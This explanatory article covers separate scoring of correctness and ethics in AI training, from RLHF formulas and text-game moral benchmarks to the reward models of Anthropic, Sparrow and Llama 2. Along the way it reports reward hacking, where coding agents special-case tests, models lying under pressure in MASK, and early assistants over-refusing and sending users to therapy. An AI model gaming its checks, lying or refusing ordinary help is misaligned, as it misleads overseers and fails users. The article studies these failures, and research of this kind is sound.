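# Scoring Task Correctness and Ethical Quality Separately When Training AI Models

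## What it means to score correctness and ethics separately

Developers train AI models such as chat assistants and coding agents partly by scoring what the models produce. Many training methods use a single number to judge both how well an output does what the user asked and how morally acceptable it is. In separate scoring, human raters or automatic checks give each output a task score and an ethics score. The ethics score can also cover the conduct behind the output. Each score is a channel, meaning a training signal that the developer collects, models and reports separately, even if a formula later combines the two.

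One reason to score correctness and ethics separately is that a single combined score doesn't show which of the two is lacking. An excellent answer with a serious moral fault and an ethically sound answer that does half the job can both score 0.5. Training treats the two alike, and a developer who sees only the 0.5 cannot tell which problem to fix.

### How a score trains a model

The best-known way to train a model on such scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), divides it into three steps. First, a developer trains a language model to follow instructions. People then compare answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Finally, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make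 high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, because it acts as a rule for choosing outputs.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to one prompt and they score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, an average of 0.5. A common family of algorithms makes the two answers above the average more likely and the two below it less likely, with larger changes for scores further from the average. The update contains no information about why an answer scored well, so whatever led to the 0.9 becomes more frequent, whether it was a sound argument or a confident tone.

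To get from people's choices to numbers, most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting the reward model minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. This loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 when the rejected answer does. Lambert points out that only differences matter, since adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. This is harmless when a developer adds two scores, but the result of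 multiplying them depends on where zero lies.

When a program can check an answer, as with math problems or software tests, developers often skip the reward model and directly reward answers that pass. For other tasks, they use preferences. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert gives the example of asking which of two poems is better, a question with no right answer.

Correctness and ethics scores are both proxies for qualities that are harder to measure. Reward hacking means raising a score without doing what its designer meant it to measure, as when a coding agent writes a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Over-optimisation means training so hard on an imperfect score that true quality falls while the score rises. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists reward hacking among the consequences of combining several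 aims into one number, which leaves shortcuts open. A separate ethics score can close some of these shortcuts, but it is also imperfect, and a model can exploit it too.

### Correctness, honesty, harm and moral acceptability

Correctness in the strict sense is agreement with the facts or with a specification, as when a sum is right or a program does what the customer ordered. Helpfulness is broader and includes relevance, clarity, completeness and often ethics. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) quotes and criticises an influential definition of helpfulness, under which an assistant should make a clear attempt at the task "as long as this isn't harmful". A rater who follows that definition includes a moral judgement in the task score.

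Harmlessness means that an answer does not harm the user or anyone else, including by helping someone do harm. Honesty is harder to define. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) finds that some researchers equate it with giving accurate information, while others want a model to say candidly what it knows and admit what it does not. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, tested accuracy and honesty separately, counting a model as dishonest when it lied under pressure but not when it was mistaken. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Many of the leading models of the time scored well on tests of truthfulness but still lied when a prompt pushed them to, so a developer who trained for accuracy alone would have had little reason to expect the model to become honest as well.

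Moral acceptability is the broadest of these ideas. An answer or action is morally acceptable if it is permissible given its harm, honesty, fairness, effect on other people's rights and the means used. A harmless answer can still be unacceptable, as when an assistant refuses to explain how to treat a burn, which lets down the person who asked.

In ordinary cases, a model can do well on correctness and badly on ethics, or the reverse. A model that misremembers a date and reports it in good faith is wrong but honest. Instructions for opening a neighbour's safe can be accurate and still help a burglar. An agent that finds the answer key to a test and copies from it has cheated, even though its result is correct.

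Few published systems score moral acceptability itself. Most score helpfulness and harm separately, which only approximates separating correctness from ethics, because a helpfulness score rewards a pleasant tone as well as the truth, and a harm score can miss cheating that hurts nobody. HH-RLHF, one dataset with this split, had been used to train more than 501 public reward models by October 2026, according to *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026). The split also depends on narrow definitions. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) observes that helpfulness and harmlessness become a single criterion if harm is never in a person's interest and withholding something in that person's interest always counts as harm.

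### Where the separation happens

A developer can separate the two judgements at four points: the question raters answer, the reward model, the rule that combines the scores, and the choice of which part of the output gets credit.

Separate scoring starts with the question put to raters. A rater asked "Which is better?" has to weigh accuracy against offence privately, and the data record only the overall verdict, so no later step can recover the judgements behind it. Lambert's lecture lists what one such preference combines: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the framing of the comparison. Asking "Which is more accurate?" and then "Which is less harmful?" records a verdict on each.

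Even with two sets of verdicts, a developer can lose the distinction by fitting one reward model to both. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for simulated control tasks, avoids this by fitting a separate reward model to each stream of feedback. To measure the loss from mixing, Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models from the small SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families on HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons, its harmlessness comparisons, or both. Of the test items that at least one of the two models trained on a single type of comparison judged correctly, the model trained on both also judged 57% correctly on helpfulness tests and 62% on safety tests.

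Those averages partly overstate the damage. On one set of deliberately misleading answers, the mixed model kept only 24% of the specialists' correct judgements. But most of the judgements it appears to have lost came from the harmlessness specialist, which got 74% of the set right. The helpfulness specialist got only 23% right, close to the mixed model's 21%. The loss on safety is harder to discount. On a set of requests that a model should decline, the harmlessness specialist was right 89% of the time, and the mixed model kept about a third of the specialists' correct judgements.

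Deciding which parts of an output a score applies to matters most when the output is long. A reward based only on the final answer misses bad reasoning along the way, so developers also build process reward models, which score each step. If an agent takes forty steps and deletes a log file at step 31, a single low score for the run makes all forty steps less likely. With separate scores, developers can apply the task score to the final answer and the ethics score to the action that broke a rule.

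### Rules for combining the scores

Let T be the task score, E the ethics score and R the combined score. A weighted sum multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results, for instance R = T + w × E. A constraint maximises T while keeping E at or above a limit. A gate cancels the credit on one score when an answer fails on the other; the simplest gate multiplies them, R = T × E. Strict priority, also called lexicographic order, compares answers on E and uses T only to break ties. Some methods don't use a formula. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* describes both training for one objective after another and merging the parameters of models trained for different goals.

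A coding agent that has to fix a bug shows how the rules differ. It can fix the bug honestly, special-case the tests so they pass while the bug remains, give a partial fix and admit it is partial, or refuse.

| What the agent does | T | E | T + 0.25 × E | T + 0.5 × E | T × E | T, if E is at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fix | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Special-cases the tests | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | excluded |
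| Honest partial fix | 0.6 | 1 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The honest fix scores highest in every column. The rules favor different responses when the agent cannot find that fix, which is also when cheating becomes the easiest way to get a high score. Under the weighted sum, the cheat earns 1 and the partial fix earns 0.6 + w, so cheating scores higher when w is below 0.4. Refusal scores higher than cheating only when w is above 1.

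Developers who set such weights often have the opposite worry, that the secondary score will outweigh the main one. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), on agents that search for information, adds a bonus for useful retrieval with a weight of 0.25, so that a fully correct answer always outranks a fully wrong one. The weight was chosen by trying several values on saved runs (3,840 in the main sample) and checking how often the bonus reversed the ranking of two answers. This safeguard is sensible for a retrieval bonus but would be a poor one for ethics, because any weight below 1 guarantees that a successful cheat outranks an honest refusal.

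When w is above 1, the sum ranks the four options in the same order as strict priority for ethics: honest fix, partial fix, refusal, cheat. This works because E is either 0 or 1 here. If graders used a finer scale and gave a small breach 0.9, w would have to exceed 10 to keep the order, and small errors in the ethics score would then outweigh large differences in the task score.

Multiplying the scores, or requiring an ethics score of at least 0.5, removes cheating at once and leaves no weight to tune. OpenAI's safe-completion training multiplies scores in a deployed system. However, multiplying gives the refusal zero, the same as the cheat, so an agent that cannot repair the bug gets no signal that admitting failure is better than faking success. A threshold can avoid this tie if answers below it receive a negative reward.

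A limit on each answer also differs from a limit on the average, which is used in Safe RLHF, a method for training chat models under a limit on harm. A limit on the average can reward an agent for cheating on some tasks. Suppose an agent is given only bugs that are too hard to fix fully. It can special-case half of them and make honest partial fixes for the other half. Its average ethics score is then 0.5, which meets the limit, and its average task score is 0.8, compared with 0.6 for an agent that never cheats.

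Strict priority works poorly when scores are fine-grained, because ties become rare and the task score hardly ever counts. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a language model to write research ideas against nine yes-or-no criteria, uses a looser version. An idea that meets at least four of the five primary criteria earns one point for each primary criterion it meets, and any other idea earns one point for each of the nine it meets. As printed, the formula ranks an idea that fails two primary criteria and meets everything else above an idea that meets all nine, with scores of 7 and 5.

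Every rule depends on the ethics score being accurate. If the grader misses the special-cased tests and gives the cheat an ethics score of 1, the cheat ties with the honest fix in every column.

### Can one number express several values?

The choice among these rules is related to an older dispute about reinforcement learning. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. Their reward is a scalar, a single number at each step, which they wrote can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". They treated learning with several objectives as a special case whose solutions do not usually generalise.

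Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), replied that scalar reward is the special case: a method that handles any number of rewards also handles one, but the reverse does not hold. They added that a weighted sum cannot select some reasonable compromises. Suppose a medical question has three possible answers: full detail (T = 1, E = 0), a refusal (T = 0, E = 1) and a cautious summary (T = 0.4, E = 0.4). A weighted sum never picks the summary, because the summary always earns 40% of the total weight and the better of the other two answers earns at least 50%. A rule that maximises the lower of the two scores does pick it. They also noted that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order when scores vary continuously. A scalar can do so for the coding agent only because the agent has four options and a yes-or-no ethics score.

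Skalse and Abate made the objection precise in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024). They proved that when a rule ranks policies by their average scores on several rewards, a single reward that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce the ranking only if the rule is a weighted sum. Such a reward therefore cannot reproduce strict priority, constraints on averages or maximising the lowest score, except in degenerate cases. The proof concerns the ranking of all policies. If a designer only wants one particular policy to rank first, and that policy always acts the same way in the same state, some scalar reward will achieve this. Skalse and Abate reply that training in complex settings seldom finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters too.

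*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) lists the conditions under which a goal can be reduced to one reward. One condition, independence, requires that a preference for A over B survive when each is mixed in equal parts with the same C. Requiring a minimum average ethics score violates this condition. If the coding agent's minimum is 0.5, always giving partial fixes is acceptable and always cheating is not. But when each is mixed equally with honest full fixes, the cheating mixture meets the minimum and becomes preferable, because its average task score is 1, against 0.8 for the honest mixture. This reversal can be read as proof that scalar rewards are too weak to express constraints, but for ethics it can be read at least as well as an argument against averaging, which lets honest fixes offset cheating.

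Some moral views hold that certain values can't be traded off against others. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts that all goals reduce to reward must also deny that values can be incomparable or incommensurable. Someone who believes that no gain in usefulness makes up for a lie can't assign honesty a finite weight relative to usefulness. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) concludes that some requirements should override lesser aims outright and never enter a weighted sum.

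Much of this matters less to the final formula than it seems to. The product T × E, computed for each answer, is a single number, and an ordinary algorithm can maximise its average. Skalse and Abate's theorem does not rule this out, because the average of a product depends on more than the two separate averages. Silver and colleagues are therefore right that one number can express a good deal, including a moral veto. But someone still has to measure T and E separately before multiplying them.

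Vamplew and colleagues' practical arguments apply to that earlier stage. If priorities change, a developer who has kept the scores separate can train under a new trade-off without asking raters to judge everything again. Separate scores also help to explain failures. When the product of T and E drops to zero for a coding agent, the agent may have cheated or may have refused, and the developer needs the two separate values to know which.

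## Game-playing agents with a game score and a separate moral label

Text games separate the two scores most cleanly. The game awards points for progress, which provide the task score, and people who did not design the points label the morality of the player's actions. Researchers built two such benchmarks, Jiminy Cricket in 2021 and MACHIAVELLI in 2023. The agents from that work are now of historical interest, but later tests still use the labels.

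### Labelling every action in 25 games

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) uses 25 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s game company. The player types commands and reads what happens next. Solving puzzles earns points, which have little to do with morality. An agent gains points in one game for gruesomely killing a lizard, and gains none in another for helping an old man. In expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

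Labelling the games required reading their source code, so a group of graduate and computer science students learned Infocom's programming language and spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines. They labelled each line where something morally significant happens, and the label appears whenever a player's action reaches that line. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player's character or others, and its degree from 1 to 3. Murder has degree 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. The labels are *pro tanto* judgements, meaning that an action counts as immoral if it has a bad aspect, even one that other considerations could outweigh.

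*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) checked some of these labels with crowd workers. Five trained workers judged each of 210 labelled game states after reading the 15 turns before it. Agreement was relatively high on whether an event was good or bad. The study used only that part of the labels, not severity or who was affected. The severity ratings are therefore probably less dependable, although the benchmark's immorality score is a sum of them.

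### Steering the agent with a moral model

Hendrycks and colleagues used the labels only for evaluation, because nobody could supply such dense feedback outside a game. They used a separate model of everyday moral judgement to change the agent's behaviour.

Their agent, CALM, has two parts. A small language model, GPT-2, proposes commands, and a second network gives each command a Q-value, an estimate of the future points that will follow from it. The moral model was RoBERTa-large, another language model, trained on short everyday situations with moral labels. It received each command as a sentence beginning with "I" and returned a score for how immoral the action was. If the score f(a) of a command a passed a threshold τ, the method subtracted 10 from the Q-value:

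Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − 10 if f(a) > τ, and Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) otherwise,

where c is the situation in the game. Suppose stealing a wallet has a Q-value of 6 and talking to its owner has 4. If the moral model flags the theft, its value drops to −4 and the agent talks instead. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a penalty large enough to ban flagged actions in effect, so the method works more like a gate than a weighted sum.

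| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| CALM, trained on points | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| CALM with the moral model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| CALM with the true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

The moral model cut immorality by 39% with almost no loss of progress. Hendrycks and colleagues report a 64% reduction in their text, but the averages in their tables give 39%. About half of the reduction came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, and in *Starcross* neither version of the agent made any progress. The agents completed less than 4% of the games on average, so the small loss of progress is weak evidence about agents that can play well.

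Other ways of using a moral signal did worse. Deducting 0.5 points from the reward for each immoral action, instead of changing the Q-values directly, lowered immorality only to 2.15 with the moral model and 1.26 with the true labels. A deduction teaches the agent after it has acted, whereas a change to the Q-value can stop it beforehand. However, a deduction can take the action's consequences into account. Making the penalty proportional to the moral model's raw score, with no threshold, led to more immorality (2.42) and less progress (3.08%), because small errors in the score then affected every choice.

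The results also depended on the choice of moral model. A model trained to estimate the pleasantness of situations left more immorality overall (2.44) but reduced the most serious acts (degree 3) from 0.054 to 0.040 per episode.

### Harm, deception and power in MACHIAVELLI

Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI in 2023. It has 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, and the player picks from a list of options at each step. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the same choice in the same scene always leads to the same next scene. The moral labels can therefore be fixed in advance.

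The labels divide ethics more finely than Jiminy Cricket's, with thirteen kinds of violation, including deception, stealing, spying and killing. Another label, disutility, records when a choice lowers other characters' well-being. Four more measure power in terms of physical energy, money, influence over others' well-being and social influence. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the reference labels as the pooled annotations of a set of experts. They trained classifiers to predict the labels, after discarding cases on which crowd workers had not reached a consensus. The classifiers were right 88.8% of the time on average, which measures how well a program can reproduce the labels, not how often two people would agree on them.

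Mujtaba and colleagues then ran several agents on ten of the test games. The table gives points as a share of those available. It gives violations and power relative to an agent that chooses at random, whose scores are set at 100.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7% | 162 | 164 |
| Trained on points with a moral model | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
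| Llama 2 7B | 12.8% | 104 | 101 |
| Llama 2 7B with a moral prompt | 12.4% | 97 | 99 |

Training on points alone more than doubled the score and raised violations by 62%. Part of that rise could come from longer playthroughs, since the benchmark adds up violations over a whole playthrough and a player who survives longer passes through more scenes. But length is unlikely to explain most of it, because the agent with a moral model, which Pan and colleagues called an artificial conscience, earned nearly as many points with only 6% more violations than random play. The artificial conscience subtracts a penalty from the Q-values of harmful actions during training, much like the one in Jiminy Cricket.

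The moral prompt had a smaller effect. Adding an ethical statement to the instructions of Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, lowered its violations from 104 to 97. Stealing fell from 91 to 80, but deception stayed at about 108 and spying rose from 105 to 112. Llama barely outscored random play, so these results are weak evidence of how a competent model would respond.

### The trade-off curve

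A chart can show each agent's game points on one axis and its violations on the other. An agent is clearly worse than another if it has fewer points and more violations. The agents that are not clearly worse than any other form the trade-off curve, or Pareto front. Along this curve, improving one score worsens the other, but a better method shifts the whole curve toward more points and fewer violations.

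Among the high-scoring agents in the MACHIAVELLI results, a small gain in game score comes with a large increase in violations. The agent trained only on points scores two percentage points higher than the agent with a moral model, but its violation index is 56 higher. A developer who looked only at points would have preferred the agent trained only on points and missed how little its extra violations had added to its score.

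Mujtaba and colleagues traced a curve without retraining their agents. They turned the Q-values into a probability for each action, P_game, and used the classifiers to compute a second set, P_moral, that favours actions without a chosen violation. The agent then picks an action with probability

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_game(a) + α × P_moral(a).

Suppose the game-trained agent would lie with probability 0.8 on its own, and the moral classifier assigns lying a probability of 0.1. With α at 0.5, the agent lies with probability 0.45. Raising α moves that probability closer to the classifier's 0.1.

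At α = 0.5, the agents averaged 100 on violations and 15.6% of the points. At α = 1, with the classifier in full control, they averaged 95 and 11.9%. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the artificial conscience. It led to fewer violations, but mixing at α = 0.5 kept about a fifth of the trained agent's lead in points over random play, while the artificial conscience kept almost nine-tenths. The advantage of mixing is that a developer can change the balance at any time. Reversing the control can also undo earlier training. When the researchers did this to agents with an artificial conscience, deception and killing rose almost to the levels of the agent trained only on points.

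The finer labels also showed a trade-off within ethics that a single ethics score would have hidden by recording only the net effect. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offer lying as the milder alternative to violence.

Hendrycks and colleagues instead drew their curve by stopping each agent after a set number of actions. Immorality built up steadily over an episode while progress slowed, so each further bit of progress came with more harm. At every episode length, the agent with the moral model did less harm than CALM would have done if stopped earlier.

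### Newer models on these and similar tests

Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *TextQuests*, gave the 25 Infocom games to 22 language models, most of them current in mid-2025. They replaced game points with checkpoints toward the ending, because the original points often reward exploration. They kept the 2021 moral labels and added up the degree of harm in each harmful action over up to 500 steps, which makes the totals much higher than in the earlier study.

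Without hints, GPT-5 made the most progress, at 37.8%, with a harm score of 17.2. Grok 4 and o3 made almost equal progress, at 31.2% and 30.9%, but Grok 4's harm score was 30.4 and o3's was 18.7. Across all 22 models, the correlation between progress and harm was about 0.5, so models that got further generally did more harm. Progress accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in harm scores.

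Longer runs followed the 2021 pattern. When Phan and colleagues extended play from 500 to 800 steps, GPT-5's progress rose by 3.4 percentage points and its harm score rose by 9 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's progress rose by 2.2 percentage points and its harm score rose from 15.9 to 39.8.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested nine models in repeated business dilemmas rather than adventure stories. In one, two companies decide each month whether to train a model on data that violates users' privacy, and a company that does so alone captures 75% of new users. The study scored payoff and morality separately. GPT-4o-mini took the moral option 76.3% of the time and earned 24.4% of the possible payoff, while Qwen-3-235B took it 7.9% of the time and earned 91.5%. All nine models behaved more morally than in a version of the games with no moral setting, but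 none was consistently moral.

The two scores add up to about 100 for every model because, whatever the opponent does, the moral option always brings the lowest payoff available in that round and the selfish one the highest. The second score therefore adds almost no information, and no method of steering could improve one without lowering the other. The two scores conflict less in MACHIAVELLI, where the moral model could remove most of the extra violations with little loss of game score because the agent had not needed them to score well.

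Some evaluators now combine the game results with other tests in a single score. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a risk index that averages six tests, including MACHIAVELLI and the harm score from TextQuests. Claude Opus 4.5, then newly released, had the lowest risk score at 33.6, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on capabilities and ninth on risk. The index also covers overconfidence and answers to dangerous biology questions, so the 33.6 alone doesn't show how much harm Claude did in the games.

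### From games to open-ended work

People could label these games in advance because a programmer or writer had already written every outcome. An agent that answers email or edits software can do things nobody foresaw, so its ethics score has to come from a judge that can evaluate actions without existing labels. Jiminy Cricket gives a rough measure of how much less effective such a judge can be than true labels. Steering with the true labels removed 96% of immoral conduct, while steering with the moral model removed 39%. That model answered only 63.4% of a hard set of everyday moral questions correctly, and a current language model would presumably come much closer to the result with true labels.

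A model that judges actions needs context as well as moral knowledge. The moral model in Jiminy Cricket received only the command, but whether taking a wallet is theft depends on whose wallet it is. Similarly, a coding agent that edits a test file may be doing its job or cheating. The labellers had an easier task because the game's text described what each action led to. Outside a game, the harm may appear weeks later or never be discovered.

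Fiction also makes the scores harder to interpret. TextQuests instructs the model to finish the game and lets it return to any earlier point. A killing it can undo is more like a puzzle move than violence, so a high harm score is poor evidence that the model would hurt real people. A low score could also mean only that the model recognised a moral test. The business dilemmas are more realistic, but they are still invented scenarios described in a prompt.

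The labels also don't show whether a harm is justified. The human experts took few unnecessary immoral actions but still scored 14.12 on immorality, because finishing the games requires some immoral actions. Under a *pro tanto* label, breaking a window counts as bad whether the player is robbing a house or rescuing someone from a fire. A deployed agent needs a judgement of the whole situation, which people are more likely to disagree about. Hendrycks and colleagues strongly discouraged using their labelling scheme in deployed systems.

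## The first chat assistants: separate data and reward models for helpfulness and harm

The developers of the first chat assistants had no game code to label, so they had to get both scores from people who read the assistants' answers. Three designs from 2022 and 2023 kept the two judgements apart to different degrees. Anthropic asked raters about helpfulness and harm in separate tasks but trained one reward model on all the ratings (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). DeepMind trained an assistant called Sparrow with one model of raters' preferences and another of rule violations (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). Meta trained its assistant with two full reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety (*Llama 2*, 2023).

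| Assistant | What raters judged | Reward models | How training combined the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant | Which answer is more helpful; in another task, which is more harmful | One for both | Inside the reward model |
| Sparrow | Which answer is best; in another task, whether Sparrow broke a given rule | Preference and rules | By adding them |
| Llama 2-Chat | Which answer is more helpful; in another task, which is safer | Helpfulness and safety | By switching between them |

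### Anthropic's two datasets and single reward model

Anthropic's raters chatted with language models, most with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two answers at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with ordinary work and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer. Bai and colleagues treated the other answer as the better one in training. They let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, which formed the basis of the public dataset HH-RLHF.

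To measure the tension between the two aims, the researchers trained reward models on mixtures that ranged from all helpfulness to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%, each with 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one kind of comparison did far worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about harm would score about 50% on the harmlessness comparisons, so the models trained only on helpfulness had learned to favor the more harmful answer. This is probably because when someone asks for help with something like a robbery, the more obliging answer is usually the more harmful one.

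The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the larger ones did well on both tests across a wider range of mixtures. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues kept all the data and multiplied the harmlessness part of the training loss by a weight λ. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest. They suggest that a large model learns to identify the kind of request and apply the matching standard. Adding comparisons of text summaries to the training data did not make large models worse at either task, so the problem seems to come from the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, not from learning several things at once.

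The conflict also appeared in the assistants trained on these scores. Some early versions told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. When Bai and colleagues split the reward by type of prompt, they found that the harmlessness score had reached the top of the range covered by the data, while the helpfulness score could still rise. A flat refusal is easy to learn and earns a high harmlessness score, so training had over-optimised that part of the reward. They could diagnose this only because the datasets were separate, since the reward model itself gave a single number.

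Bai and colleagues traced part of the problem to their instructions, which had raters pick the worse answer. The data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but few good replies to harmful requests, such as replies that explain the harm and try to dissuade the person. They partly fixed the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and advised other developers to have raters pick the better answer.

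The helpfulness score was also a poor measure of correctness. Raters had instructions to reward honesty, but they did little fact-checking and often preferred answers with broken web links. On one test item, the reward model scored a polished but inaccurate account of US presidential elections much higher than an answer that admitted not knowing.

Despite these faults, the assistant trained on both kinds of data was much less harmful than one trained on helpfulness data alone, and it was still very helpful. Anthropic again collected the two kinds of data separately in its next project, *Constitutional AI* (2022), which used human comparisons only for helpfulness and an AI model's judgements for harmlessness.

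### Sparrow's rules

Sparrow answered factual questions, using web searches where useful. Glaese and colleagues replaced the broad question about harm with 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". Eleven of them concern specific harms, including insults, stereotypes and pretending to be human. Seven concern misinformation, four concern helpfulness, and one is a general ban on harmful statements.

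In each conversation, a rater saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then judged whether it had. DeepMind collected 14,576 of these conversations and used them to train a rule model, which estimates the probability that Sparrow broke a given rule in a given conversation. In a separate task, raters picked the best of several answers, and DeepMind used those choices to train the preference model.

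Specific rules made better use of limited data. Glaese and colleagues used 538 conversations to train one model to classify violations of each rule and another to classify conversations only as safe or unsafe. In tests, the rule-by-rule model ranked a conversation with a violation above one without 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the general model. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. Raters also agreed with each other more about specific rules. But when raters looked for harm in general, at least 19 of 566 conversations exposed a harm that no specific rule covered.

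DeepMind combined the two models' scores in two ways. When Sparrow wrote several candidate answers and had to choose one, it used a product:

score = σ(P − P̄) × (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n),

where P is the answer's preference score, P̄ is the average preference score, σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and fᵢ is the probability that the answer follows rule i. This looks like a gate, but the n-th root weakens it a great deal. Suppose an answer has a 95% chance of breaking one of the 23 rules and is certain to follow the rest. Its rule term is 0.05^(1/23), or 0.88, so a near-certain violation costs it only 12% of its score. An answer that raters would prefer to an average one just 57% of the time could make up the difference. During reinforcement learning, the reward was a sum of the preference score and the mean of the rule scores, after rescaling, so each rule again had only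 a small share.

When raters tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. That figure covers 18 rules, seven of them about misinformation, so it mixes ethics with correctness. Training on preference alone made answers more popular but increased violations. Adding the rule model or adding hostile conversations to the training prompts reduced violations, and doing both reduced them most.

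Sparrow did not improve on five rules, which covered stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues give three possible reasons. To protect raters' well-being, they had collected less data on sensitive rules; Sparrow could often find web pages that supported a bad answer; and many of the raters who chose the best answers had never seen the rules and may have unknowingly rewarded violations. Lack of data explains the result for insults (562 ratings) more convincingly than for medical advice (1,168), since Sparrow did improve on the financial advice rule, which had only 1,013. If the cause was that raters had not seen the rules, the preference model was rewarding some answers that the rule model penalized, and more rule data alone would not have fixed the problem.

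Some harms can't be detected by scoring conversations one at a time. On a test of gender stereotypes scored from 0 (no bias) to 1 (always choosing the stereotype), reinforcement learning raised the bias score from 0.06 to 0.10. An assistant can lean toward a stereotype across many answers without making a stereotyped statement in any of them, so a rule against such statements cannot catch this bias.

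### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta went further and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. *Llama 2* explains that a single model would have to learn both which answer is better and how to tell hostile prompts from innocent ones, and that the tension between the two aims might interfere with its training. Separate annotation tasks also let Meta give annotators detailed instructions for each. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in total.

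The two models still shared some data. The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of safety and public data. Helpfulness comparisons made up 10% of the safety model's data and improved its accuracy when both answers were safe. This sharing probably explains why, unlike Anthropic's specialists, neither model fell below chance on the other's test.

| Reward model | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons | Accuracy on safety comparisons |
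|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety | 56.2% | 64.5% |

Each reward model did best on its own test, which *Llama 2* presents as a sign of the tension between helpfulness and safety. But the safety model scored only 1.7 percentage points higher than the helpfulness model on the safety test, and the comparison doesn't show how one model trained equally on both kinds of data would have done.

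To train the assistant, Meta used one score or the other for each answer. If S is the safety score and H the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, the reward R was

R = S if the prompt carried a tag as potentially risky, or if S < 0.15; R = H otherwise.

An answer to an untagged prompt with a helpfulness score of 0.9 receives a reward of 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, but 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16. Raising the safety score further does not change the reward. On a tagged prompt, the helpfulness score has no effect, so a useful safe answer beats a refusal only if the safety model gives it a higher score.

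Meta chose the threshold of 0.15 based on results from its safety test. On that test, 89% of the answers scoring below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored below it. If the same were true of untagged prompts, almost half of their unsafe answers would have been rewarded for helpfulness alone. The tags were therefore important, because on tagged prompts the safety score applied whatever its value.

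The safety model was better suited to separating safe answers from unsafe ones than to ranking answers within either group. It ranked a safe answer above an unsafe one 94% of the time. When both answers were safe, it ranked them correctly 57% of the time, and when both were unsafe, 60%, not far above guessing. On tagged prompts, however, training pushed the assistant toward ever higher safety scores, including in the range where the safety model could barely tell one safe answer from another.

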